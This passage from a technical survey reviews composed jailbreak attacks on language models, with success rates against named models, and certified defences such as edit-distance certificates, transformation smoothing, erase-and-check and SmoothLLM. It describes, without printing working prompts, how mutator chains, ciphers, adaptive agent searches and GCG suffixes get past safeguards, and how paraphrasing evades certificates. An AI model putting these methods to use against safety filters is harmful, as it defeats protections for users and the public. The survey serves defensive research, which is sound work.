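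A single random composition did poorly. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, a success rate of 7% to 9% per attempt would explain the results. Errors by the judge add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has about a 22% chance of flagging at least one of 25 harmless responses. Trying each of the 20 transformations once, without composing them, worked about as well as trying 25 random compositions. Huang's results therefore show that composition gives an attacker a nearly endless supply of further attempts, each about as good as a transformation from the original list, but not that a composition is stronger than its parts.

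### Most pairs do not beat their parts

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether combining two attacks works better than using one. They took twelve simple transformations, called mutators, and formed all 132 ordered pairs of different mutators. Each mutator was a language model instructed to rewrite a request in a certain way, for example by translating it or placing it in a fictional story. They applied every pair to 520 harmful requests and sent the results to three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

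A pair counted as successful only if both rewritings left recognisable traces in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either mutator alone. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions. No pair did so on all three models.

Many pairs of mutators failed because the second rewrite destroyed the first. When the first mutator scrambled characters, the second often cleaned up the text or could not work with it. The strongest mutator, the fictional story, succeeded alone on 47% to 70% of requests, and adding another mutator usually lowered its success rate. The team also excluded about half of the pairs because too few of their prompts showed traces of both mutators, so the share of successes among the remaining pairs was about twice the share among all pairs.

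This seems to conflict with the results of Wei and colleagues, but they chose combinations they expected to work, while Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair. A typical composition is no improvement, but an attacker can ignore those and use the few that are large improvements.

### Why pairs do not bound a searching attacker

Bugnot and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers who adapt to the model's responses, and they describe their result as a lower bound on the threat. We can infer little from it about longer chains. Twelve mutators allow about 270,000 chains of up to five steps, and the success rates of pairs do not limit those of triples. Suppose a system has a prompt filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, and each of three transformations defeats a different one of these safeguards and no others. Every pair fails because one safeguard still works, but all three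 transformations together always succeed.

Repeating an encoded attack can also make it much more likely to succeed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, studied SAGE, a defence that instructs a model to assess a request before answering it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a single attempt with an encoded request succeeded 4.7% of the time. With a hundred attempts per request, the encoding succeeded at least once for 67% of requests, compared with 3% for random changes to the characters. On two other small models, a hundred attempts with the encoding succeeded at least once for 22% and 15% of requests.

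The 67% result is less strange than it looks when Zhang and colleagues stress that it is nine times the sum of 4.7% and 3%. Most of the gain comes from being allowed to try again. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. In SAGE, the model produces its assessment and its answer in a single run, so each new attempt gives the assessment another chance to be wrong. The result also depends on what counts as harmful, and only 24% of the requests led to an answer with specific, usable detail.

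If a model picks its words at random, a certificate that each attempt has at most a 1% chance of producing a harmful output still allows up to a 63% chance of at least one harmful output over a hundred independent attempts.

Newer searches rewrite and merge attacks instead of only chaining them. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned 47 published attacks into programs and had an AI agent rewrite and combine them, using the target models' responses as feedback. Rewriting raised the 47 attacks' average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The agent also built fifteen combinations, each merging the inner workings of two attacks, which beat the stronger of the two by 10.7 percentage points on average. That gain is probably inflated because the agent had refined the combinations on the same 50 requests used to measure it. On 50 new requests, the three best combinations still succeeded 82%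 to 87% of the time, averaged over seven models, compared with 27% to 56% for the five best original attacks.

In a further test, an agent could choose and adapt attacks separately for each request, with at most ten queries to the model. It succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The development phase had included a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have raised the success rate on that model.

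These programs take the model as an input and choose their next step based on its replies. If a whole conversation is treated as one long input, an open language already contains every string these programs can produce, and their only advantage is that they find the harmful strings faster.

### Composed attacks on current models

People who attack deployed systems do combine techniques. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers. Nineteen used ciphers, and some stacked several strategies.

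*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the broadest recent test of combined jailbreaks. The researchers gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five such domains.

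| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The zeros reflect a real difference between developers, but they are far from a certificate, even for this one library. When 1,000 random draws produce no success, the true share of successes could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. This statistical guarantee applies only to attackers who draw combinations at random, as the test did.

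The test also left out much of what an attacker can do. Timm and colleagues allowed at most one re-encoding of the text or change of medium in each combination, because they found that chains of them tended to produce prompts that models could not read. They also excluded searches that adapt to the model's responses, because of their cost. These limits help explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could resist all 1,500 combinations yet fail on every request in the test by Ma and colleagues, whose agent could pick a new attack for each request. Ma and colleagues also used requests that covered harm in general, whereas Timm and colleagues looked for a single combination that works across a domain in which developers have concentrated their safeguards.

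Adaptive search does not always succeed so often. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it. The strongest method, an automated search that develops promising prompts and drops the rest, succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Claude Fable 5, 8.5% to Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to Claude Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording of the request did almost as well as the full search. With a stricter judge, different requests and a different search, the success rate can evidently fall from nearly 100% to below 10%. All three models still failed on some requests, and one failure is enough to refute a claim that a model is robust to all inputs.

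### The argument from composition

Many people conclude from such results that certification is hopeless against attackers who compose transformations. Their reasoning can be set out in three premises:

1. A certificate names a set of inputs and says nothing about inputs outside it.
2. For any set short of all inputs, some composition of transformations takes an attacker outside it.
3. For a useful model, a guarantee over all inputs is either false or impossible to prove.

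Therefore, no certificate for a useful model covers attackers who can compose transformations.

The first two premises imply that if a certificate covered such attackers, its set would have to contain all inputs. By the third, no useful model has such a certificate. The first premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two.

The second premise is true of an open language, as the constant functions show. It is false of a bounded library, because the reachable set is finite and can be named in full. Certificates exist for sets produced by a limited number of rewriting steps. For an unbounded library, the premise depends on the transformations, since the three letter ciphers reach at most 52 strings however often they are composed. The argument therefore fails as a claim about composition in general. The freedom to write new transformations is what takes the attacker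 outside every named set.

The third premise is easy to defend if the certified property is a stable label, because a useful model needs at least two labels and a guarantee over all inputs permits only one. It is much harder to defend if the property is harmless output. A model that refuses everything is harmless on all inputs, so the premise depends heavily on what "useful" means. Rando and colleagues come close to endorsing the premise. They note that certified defences for images relied on bounded changes to the input, and they see little hope for principled defences of language models, where attacks have no such bound and harm has no formal definition. Their argument explains why certification is difficult, but it does not prove that every useful model fails on some input, or that nobody could prove the safety of one that never fails.

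## Certificates for bounded compositions of transformations

Many certificates cover composed attacks even though nobody designed them for the purpose. Suppose a classifier has a certified radius R around an input x, measured in some metric d, and an attacker applies the transformations t₁, t₂, …, tₙ one after another. Suppose also that tᵢ never moves any input by more than cᵢ. By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than one with detours, so

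d(x, tₙ(… t₂(t₁(x)) …)) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

If this sum is less than R, the final input is still inside the ball, and the certificate covers it.

### Adding up small steps

This additive rule depends only on the limits cᵢ, so it holds for nested compositions in any order, including those that use transformations devised after the proof. Each limit must hold for every input, not just x, because t₂ acts on the output of t₁.

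For text, the usual metric is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Deleting a character is one edit, and swapping two neighbouring characters takes at most two. Two swaps followed by a deletion therefore take at most five edits, so a certified radius of six covers them, even if the deletion removes a letter that an earlier swap has moved. Adding up the edits for each step can overestimate the distance. For example, swapping two neighbouring letters and then swapping them back counts as four edits, although the text is unchanged.

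The rule does not help against a re-encoding that changes every character. Suppose a cipher replaces each character of a 100-character request with a symbol that does not occur in it. The result is 100 edits away from the original, so the certified radius would have to be at least 100. But a ball of that radius around the request contains every text of up to 100 characters, since any of them can be reached by substituting characters and deleting those left over. A classifier with such a certificate would have to give all these texts the same label. No useful classifier can do that, so a better proof technique would not help. The cipher is trivial to undo, but edit distance does not account for this.

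### Certificates under edit distance

Certified radii for text are still small. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computed deterministic certificates for small convolutional networks, which apply the same weighted sums to every short stretch of a text. They multiplied constants computed for each layer to get a Lipschitz constant G, the most that one edit can change the margin between two labels. A text with margin m therefore keeps its label for up to m/G edits, rounded down.

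Ordinary training makes G far too large. One network labelled 87% of film-review sentences correctly, but its G was about 129 and it had no certificates. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This made certificates possible but cut accuracy on the same task to about 67%.

They had more success on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. Their best network labelled 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly, with a certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. They could also check every one-edit variant of each text, up to 85,686 per text, and found the network robust on 62.1% of texts. The proof missed more than a third of these robust cases, but it took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the full check. For two edits, the full check was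 too slow. The strongest attack left 46.5% of texts correctly labelled, so the true accuracy under two edits lies between 13.9% and 46.5%.

This method does not yet apply to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Attention is an obstacle to Lipschitz methods, and a single edit can change how the software splits a text into tokens. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems. In *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), the noise consists of deletions. A program deletes each token with probability ψ, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most common label.

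Suppose a label wins a share p of the votes and the attacker then inserts one token. The program deletes that token with probability ψ, and when it does, the remaining text has the same distribution as it would without the attack. The label therefore keeps a share of at least ψp after one insertion and at least ψʳp after r insertions. Similar reasoning gives at least p − (1 − ψʳ) after r substitutions and 1 − (1 − p)/ψʳ after r deletions. With ψ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the label is guaranteed to keep its majority after 21 deletions or 6 insertions, but only after 5 substitutions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) identifies substitutions as the worst case in general, so a certificate for r edits of any kind has to allow for r substitutions.

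Earlier work used the same ψ for every text. Huang and colleagues increased ψ with the length of the text, because a long text stays recognisable after heavier deletion. They tested this with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on four tasks, including spam detection and the classification of film reviews. The mean certified radius grew by more than 50% on average, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most about two percentage points.

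They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each further edit to a text of 200 tokens multiplies the number of possible results by a few million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for sameness of meaning. For example, inserting "not" is a single edit but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

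### Specifications with budgets

An edit-distance ball contains every possible edit, including many that a developer may not care about. Listing only the relevant changes makes the perturbation set much smaller. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that a text from AG News has at most 722 variants if the attacker may replace one character with a neighbour on the keyboard, compared with 85,686 if the attacker may make any single edit.

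Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a language for such lists, together with a training method called A3T. A specification in this language is a set of pairs

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)},

where the budget δᵢ is the maximum number of times that the transformation Tᵢ may act. Each transformation consists of a match predicate and a rewrite. The predicate, usually a regular expression, picks out the parts of a text on which the transformation can act. The rewrite gives the set of permitted replacements for such a part.

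For example, one transformation might replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another might swap two neighbouring vowels. If each has a budget of one, "This house is nice" has six variants, counting the original, because the second word can be "house" or "huose" and the last can be any of the three adjectives.

The matched parts must belong to the original text and may not overlap. In the example, the "ea" in "pleasant" is never swapped, because "pleasant" is the result of a rewrite. The language therefore covers side-by-side combinations but not nested compositions, such as the chain from "lift" to "back". Unlike with an open attack language, the defender writes the specification, and the perturbation set is finite by design.

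### The stretched hull

The number of variants grows so quickly that Zhang and colleagues enclosed them in a simpler set instead of listing them all. A network represents each character or word as a vector, its embedding, so a text of fixed length corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions. For a text x, one lists only the points x₁, …, xₘ that a single use of a single transformation can produce. If D = δ₁ + … + δₙ is the total budget, one then moves each of these points D times as far away from x:

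vᵢ = x + D(xᵢ − x).

The enclosing set is the convex hull of x and the points vᵢ, the set of all their weighted averages. Zhang and colleagues proved that this hull contains every variant the specification permits.

The proof requires that rewrites not overlap. Suppose a variant y uses k ≤ D rewrites. Since they change separate parts of the text, y − x is the sum of k single changes, each equal to 1/D times one of the stretched changes vᵢ − x. So y is a weighted average in which k of the corners have weight 1/D each and x has the remaining weight, 1 − k/D. If one rewrite could act on the result of another, the changes would not add up this way.

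Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the text "cc". One transformation replaces a letter with the previous letter of the alphabet, another replaces a letter with the next, and each has a budget of one. For simplicity, suppose the embeddings of b, c and d are the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Then "cc" is the point (0, 0), and single rewrites lead to (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). Stretching these points by the total budget of two gives (−2, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2), whose hull is a diamond. The variants "bd" and "db", at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), are the midpoints of two of its edges.

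The diamond also contains points between the letters that correspond to no text, as well as "bb" and "dd", which the specification excludes because each would use one transformation twice. To pass the diamond through a network, one usually replaces it with the smallest box around it and applies interval bounds. This box runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, so it also includes (2, 2), which would be "ee" if the letters were evenly spaced. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, like interval bounds in general.

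### Exhaustive accuracy and the number of variants

The hull works only if all variants have the same length, since an insertion or deletion shifts everything after it. A3T therefore splits the specification during training. It searches for the most damaging insertions, deletions, duplications and swaps, then builds a hull of possible substitutions around each text it finds. The search may miss the worst case, so training alone does not prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked every variant of each test text after training. They define exhaustive accuracy as the share of test texts for which the network labels all variants correctly. This equals the certified accuracy that a sound and complete verifier would find.

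On AG News, the attacker could make up to two swaps of neighbouring characters and two replacements with neighbouring keys, all within the first 35 characters. Exhaustive accuracy was 60.1% with ordinary training and 86.8% with A3T, while accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed (87.5% and 86.9%). SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, was harder. With up to two deletions of common words such as "the", two duplicated words and two synonyms, A3T raised exhaustive accuracy from 42.4% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 82.4% to 77.7%. A standard attack had put the ordinary network's accuracy under these changes at 54.8%, which is 12 percentage points too high.

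Zhang and colleagues also tried building hulls for all the transformations, with no search. On AG News this worked as well as A3T. On SST2, with a character-level network and a budget of one swap and one replacement, exhaustive accuracy was 47.0%, close to A3T's 48.7%. But the network labelled only 58.8% of unaltered sentences correctly, compared with 70.2% for A3T and 77.0% for ordinary training. With two possible labels, 58.8% is not much better than guessing. The hull was so much larger than the real perturbation set that training the network to handle points no attacker could reach reduced its accuracy on real sentences.

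Even modest budgets can make a full check impossible. At a speed of 1,000 texts per second, checking a single starting text would take about:

| Permitted changes | Variants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 deleted common words and 2 synonyms in a text of 56 tokens | 68,002 | 1 minute |
| Up to 4 deleted characters and 2 replaced ones, within the first 30 characters | 7,499,469 | 2 hours |
| Up to 4 deleted characters and 1 replaced one, anywhere in 300 characters | 20,252,321,116 | 234 days |

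Some robustness carries over to budgets larger than those used in training. When Zhang and colleagues raised the permitted number of deleted common words from one to four, a network trained for two lost only 1.1 percentage points of exhaustive accuracy. Another network lost 11.4 points when they made the same increase for duplicated words. Only the exhaustive check revealed this difference, so these results give no assurance about budgets too large to check.

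The hull also requires a first layer that computes weighted sums of a fixed-length input. This excludes recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and update an internal state after each. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) certifies LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with a method called ARC. According to Goyal and colleagues, ARC builds its perturbation sets from the transformations introduced with A3T.

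ARC processes the text in the same order as the network and, at each step, computes a set containing every state the permitted variants could produce. Variants that begin alike share their first steps, so ARC can handle perturbation sets too large to enumerate. Its proofs can also cover deleted and duplicated words, because a recurrent network accepts texts of any length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues nevertheless describe ARC as suited to only a small number of changes.

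### Transformations closed under composition

Robustness to a transformation can be certified even when the transformation moves the input a long way. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.4 to all 150,000 numbers of a colour picture moves it a Euclidean distance of about 155, while smoothing certificates for photographs have radii of a few units at most. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certified changes of this size by using the fact that brightening a picture twice is the same as brightening it once by a larger amount.

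Let φ(x, α) be the result of applying a transformation φ to x with parameter α, such as the strength of a blur. Li and colleagues call φ resolvable if for every α there is a function γ_α from parameters to parameters such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)) for every input x and parameter β.

They also require γ_α to be one-to-one and continuously differentiable with a non-vanishing Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. The equation means that applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. Repeating this argument reduces a chain of any length to a single application, so the family of transformations is closed under composition.

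For Gaussian blur, with α as the squared width of the blur, γ_α(β) is α + β, so ten blurs with α = 1 equal one blur with α = 10. For brightness and contrast together, suppose the transformation adds b to every pixel and then multiplies the result by eᵏ. Applying it with parameters (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) equals applying it once with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. This is exact only if the software doesn't cut off values below 0 or above 1. If it does, brightening a picture and then darkening it by the same amount may permanently remove detail.

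The certificate comes from smoothing over the transformation's parameters instead of pixels. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label among the copies φ(x, ε), where ε is random. If an attacker first applies the transformation with parameter α, the copies become φ(φ(x, α), ε), which equals φ(x, γ_α(ε)). The attack therefore only changes the distribution of the noise. If γ_α(β) = α + β and the noise is normal, the formula for pixel changes, R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), also applies to α. The certificate can cover large pixel changes because the attacker controls one or two numbers instead of 150,000.

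Li and colleagues showed that combinations of blur, horizontal or vertical shifts, brightness and contrast are still resolvable. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images from each dataset.

| Composed transformations | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.6% | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | 90.2% | 58.2% | 32.8% |
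| Rotation and brightness | 97.0% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Rotation, brightness and any pixel change of Euclidean size up to 0.05 | 96.6% | 55.2% | 26.6% |

The permitted ranges differ between datasets. For ImageNet, the combination in the second row allows shifts of up to 10 pixels and changes of up to 20% in brightness and contrast. Adaptive attacks within these ranges reduced an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 4.0%. The smoothed classifier still classified 47.4% of photographs correctly under such attacks, so its certified accuracy of 32.8% is probably somewhat below its true robustness.

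Rotation isn't resolvable. Software computes each pixel of a rotated picture by averaging neighbouring pixels of the original, so two rotations by 15° give a slightly different picture from one rotation by 30°. Li and colleagues addressed this by rotating the picture to many closely spaced angles and certifying a small Euclidean ball around each result. They proved that every angle in between gives a picture inside one of the balls. This proof covers a single rotation by any angle in the range. A second rotation adds more averaging error, and the certificate covers the result only if that error fits within the extra pixel change allowed in the last row.

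More recent certificates cover changes that have no simple formula in terms of pixels. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use two text descriptions to define a one-parameter path through the embeddings of a model that relates pictures to text. They made the embedding of a picture of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, gradually more "triangular" and calculated that the label changes to "samosa" 77% of the way along the path. The calculation is exact for the embeddings, but the embedding of a real photograph of a more triangular dumpling may not lie on that path.

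### Joint budgets for images and text

An attacker may also change several parts of an input at once, such as a picture and its caption. Separate certificates for the picture and the caption do not cover this, because each assumes that the other part stays the same. Suppose a filter flags a meme when the sum of its image score and text score is above zero, and a certain meme's sum is 1. If the permitted image changes can lower the sum by up to 0.8, and so can the permitted text changes, neither is enough to evade the filter alone. Together they can lower the sum to −0.6, so the filter no longer flags the meme.

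The additive rule avoids this problem because all the steps share a single budget, but pixels and tokens have no natural common unit. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) solved this by randomly replacing some of the tokens, adding normally distributed noise to the image, and working out the worst case for the pair. In that worst case, all the votes for "unsafe" come from the noisy pairs whose probability the attack reduces most, as measured by the probability after the attack divided by the probability before. This ratio is the text's ratio times the image's ratio, so the worst case depends on a cut-off for the product. Delattre and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs for text and image cannot in general reproduce it.

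They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a filter that judges pictures together with text, using memes that it considered unsafe only as a whole. The attacker could append tokens to the text and change the image by a limited Euclidean distance. Averages over 100 memes were:

| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

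The two joint figures do not hold at the same time, because 3.76 is the image radius when the attacker may append only one token. With three tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%, and with five or more tokens it was close to zero even for tiny image changes. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget was only 0.33 tokens, so most memes had no text certificate. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a larger budget would include texts that the filter should pass.

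These budgets also depend on an unusually low threshold. The smoothed filter flags a meme if it classifies more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies as unsafe, or about one in 22,000. With σ = 1, this threshold alone gives an image radius of about 3.9 to a meme that the filter flags on half its noisy copies, whereas a majority vote would give it a radius of zero. The low threshold makes it hard to get an unsafe meme past the filter, but it also means that very few misclassified copies are enough to block a harmless meme. The certificate applies only to memes that the filter already flags, and it does not limit these false alarms. Computing the full range of joint budgets took about 500 seconds per meme on a modern graphics processor, three times as long as a certificate for the image alone.

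### Conditions for certifying a composition

Finite budgets, small steps and closure under composition can each make composed attacks certifiable, but only with some further limit. A finite budget guarantees only that a full check would eventually end, and that check could still involve 20 billion variants. Small steps need a limit on their total, because enough single-character edits turn any text into any other. Closure reduces a chain of transformations to one, but the parameter of that transformation still needs a limit, because enough blurring makes any photograph uniform.

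The conditions can also be combined. Suppose an attacker may apply the three letter ciphers described earlier as often as they like and also make up to k single-character edits, in any order. The additive rule doesn't help here because a cipher may change every letter. But a letter cipher replaces equal letters with equal letters and different letters with different ones, so applying it to two texts doesn't change the edit distance between them. An edit made before a cipher therefore has the same effect as some edit made after it, and every result is within k edits of one of the at most 52 texts that the ciphers alone can produce. Fifty-two edit-distance certificates of radius k, all for the same label, therefore cover every such chain, however long. To be certified this way, a filter must recognise the request in all 52 encodings.

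The same reasoning fails for Base64. Inserting one character before encoding changes how Base64 groups everything after it, so a single edit may alter most of the encoded text. The list of encodings is also infinite unless one limits the number of encoding rounds.

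## Certificates for language models against altered prompts

Most certificates against jailbreaks cover a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, not the language model's answers. The filter has to keep flagging a harmful request after an attacker alters it. Guaranteeing that an altered harmless request is still labelled harmless matters much less, since few people would disguise a harmless request as a harmful one. The filter can therefore reject a prompt on weak evidence, as long as it does not reject too many harmless prompts.

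Much of this work responded to GCG, an automated attack from 2023. It searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. With twenty added tokens, it succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting*. The procedure runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen number d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts.

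Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the procedure's deletions removes exactly that suffix and leaves P, which the filter flags, so the procedure rejects the prompt. This holds whatever the suffix contains, so 21 runs of the filter cover every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens.

The procedure therefore rejects at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter flags among unattacked ones, so testing the filter on unattacked requests is enough to obtain the certified rate. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues measured a rate of 92% on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. This means erase-and-check with d = 20 rejects at least 92% of these requests, whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens follows them. It also let through 94% of harmless prompts.

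A small classifier trained for the task did better, correctly labelling 100% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones. The 100% comes from 120 requests held back from the same collection, so the true miss rate could be about 2.5%, and it may be higher for other kinds of request. The result depends on the deletions, because when the team adapted GCG to attack the classifier alone, 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it.

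Rejecting a prompt on a single flag also gives much stronger guarantees than a majority vote. If the procedure rejected a prompt only when the filter flagged most of the shortened texts, an attacker could evade it by adding so many tokens that half of those texts still contained some. Kumar and colleagues proved that such a vote cannot certify suffixes longer than d/2.

The guarantee is stated in tokens, but attackers send text, so letters typed directly after the request may merge with its last word into a different token. Deleting whole tokens then fails to restore the request. Deleting characters instead would solve this problem but require more checks.

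### Insertions in other places

Erase-and-check also works when the attacker adds tokens elsewhere, but it then has to try many more deletions. If the attacker inserts one unbroken block of up to 20 tokens, and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, the filter must check 1,811 texts. If the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere, the procedure has to delete every possible subset up to the permitted size. For up to three scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt, that makes

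1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

checks. Kumar and colleagues tested scattered insertions only up to three tokens, on 30 prompts. The certified share of harmful requests stays at 92% in all these cases, because it depends only on the filter's accuracy on plain requests.

Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one text in 10,000, independently, 21 checks would reject 0.2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks would reject 17%. With 166,751 checks, hardly any prompt would pass. Real errors are not independent, and training on shortened prompts reduces them. With the trained classifier, more than 99% of harmless prompts passed even when the procedure deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens. But the harmless prompts in the main test averaged about 15 tokens, so the results may not hold for a pasted report of several thousand tokens.

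The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. If the filter flags "How do I build a bomb", erase-and-check must reject "How do I build a bomb shelter", because the second prompt is the first plus a short suffix. A better filter would not prevent this, since the certificate covers every suffix, including those that make the request harmless.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a version that uses less compute by checking only a random fifth of the shortened texts. It caught more than 90% of GCG's attacks, but it has no certificate because it may skip the one deletion that restores the request.

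### Rewritten requests

The proof doesn't hold if the attacker changes the request itself. If the attacker replaces the fourth token of a ten-token harmful request with a synonym, every shortened text either contains the synonym or has nothing in its place, so none of them matches the original request. The filter may well flag the new wording, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request to future work.

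Erase-and-check covers some compositions. If an attacker adds tokens in several rounds, even inside earlier additions, the version for scattered tokens covers the result as long as the total is at most d. If the filter flags a request written in a letter cipher, the procedure also rejects that ciphertext with any suffix of up to d tokens. The same holds if the attacker adds the suffix before enciphering everything, because a letter cipher leaves the added text at the end.

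The certificate does not cover a paraphrase of the whole prompt. If the attacker appends a suffix and then has a language model reword everything, the suffix mixes with the original prompt, and no deletion is guaranteed to leave a text that the filter is known to flag. An attack language with even one such transformation can therefore produce prompts outside the certificate in two steps.

### SmoothLLM

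*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fragility of GCG's suffixes. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack success rate on two small models to below 1%. The defence makes N copies of a prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the defence returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless ones.

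Let α be the probability that a single altered copy leads to a harmless answer. The copies are independent, so the probability that the defence returns a harmless answer is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the probability of at least five harmless answers is about 99.4%. The vote amplifies whatever usually happens to a single copy. With α = 0.2, the defence returns a harmless answer only 3.3% of the time.

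The guarantee depends on how α is derived. Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Then α is the chance that the random changes alter at least k of the suffix's characters.

Suppose the last 100 characters of a 240-character prompt are the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. About ten of these will fall in the suffix. The vote almost always succeeds if k = 6, where α is about 0.98, but almost always fails if k = 15, where α is about 0.03. If k is more than 24, no copy stops the attack.

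Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption. It concerns how the model responds to a particular attack, so the only way to tell whether their certificate covers a suffix is to run that suffix through the model. Coverage under the erase-and-check certificate depends on the suffix's length, which anyone can check by counting tokens.

The defence requires generating N answers instead of one, each from a slightly garbled prompt. Robey and colleagues report a modest loss of quality on ordinary tasks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and adds a "rectify" stage after the disruption, meant to keep the model helpful.

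### The probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that real suffixes are not k-unstable. They generated attacks with GCG and with PAIR, which uses a language model to reword requests, and measured how often the attacks succeeded after changing different numbers of characters. The success rate declined gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 4% after six changed characters and levels off at 1.3%.

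They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, "(k, ε)-unstable", under which the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. This makes α at least (1 − ε) times the chance that at least k changes fall in the suffix. In their worked case, which uses the 240-character prompt described above, k = 6 and ε = 0.05, so the bound is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Ten copies then stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time, although two would be enough to meet the 95% that the example requires.

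These figures depend on how one estimates ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take it from a curve that averages over many suffixes, but the formula needs a value for the specific suffix used in the attack. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, or that one suffix in twenty always survives. In the second case, no number of copies would stop that suffix, and the defence would succeed 95% of the time overall, not 99.99%.

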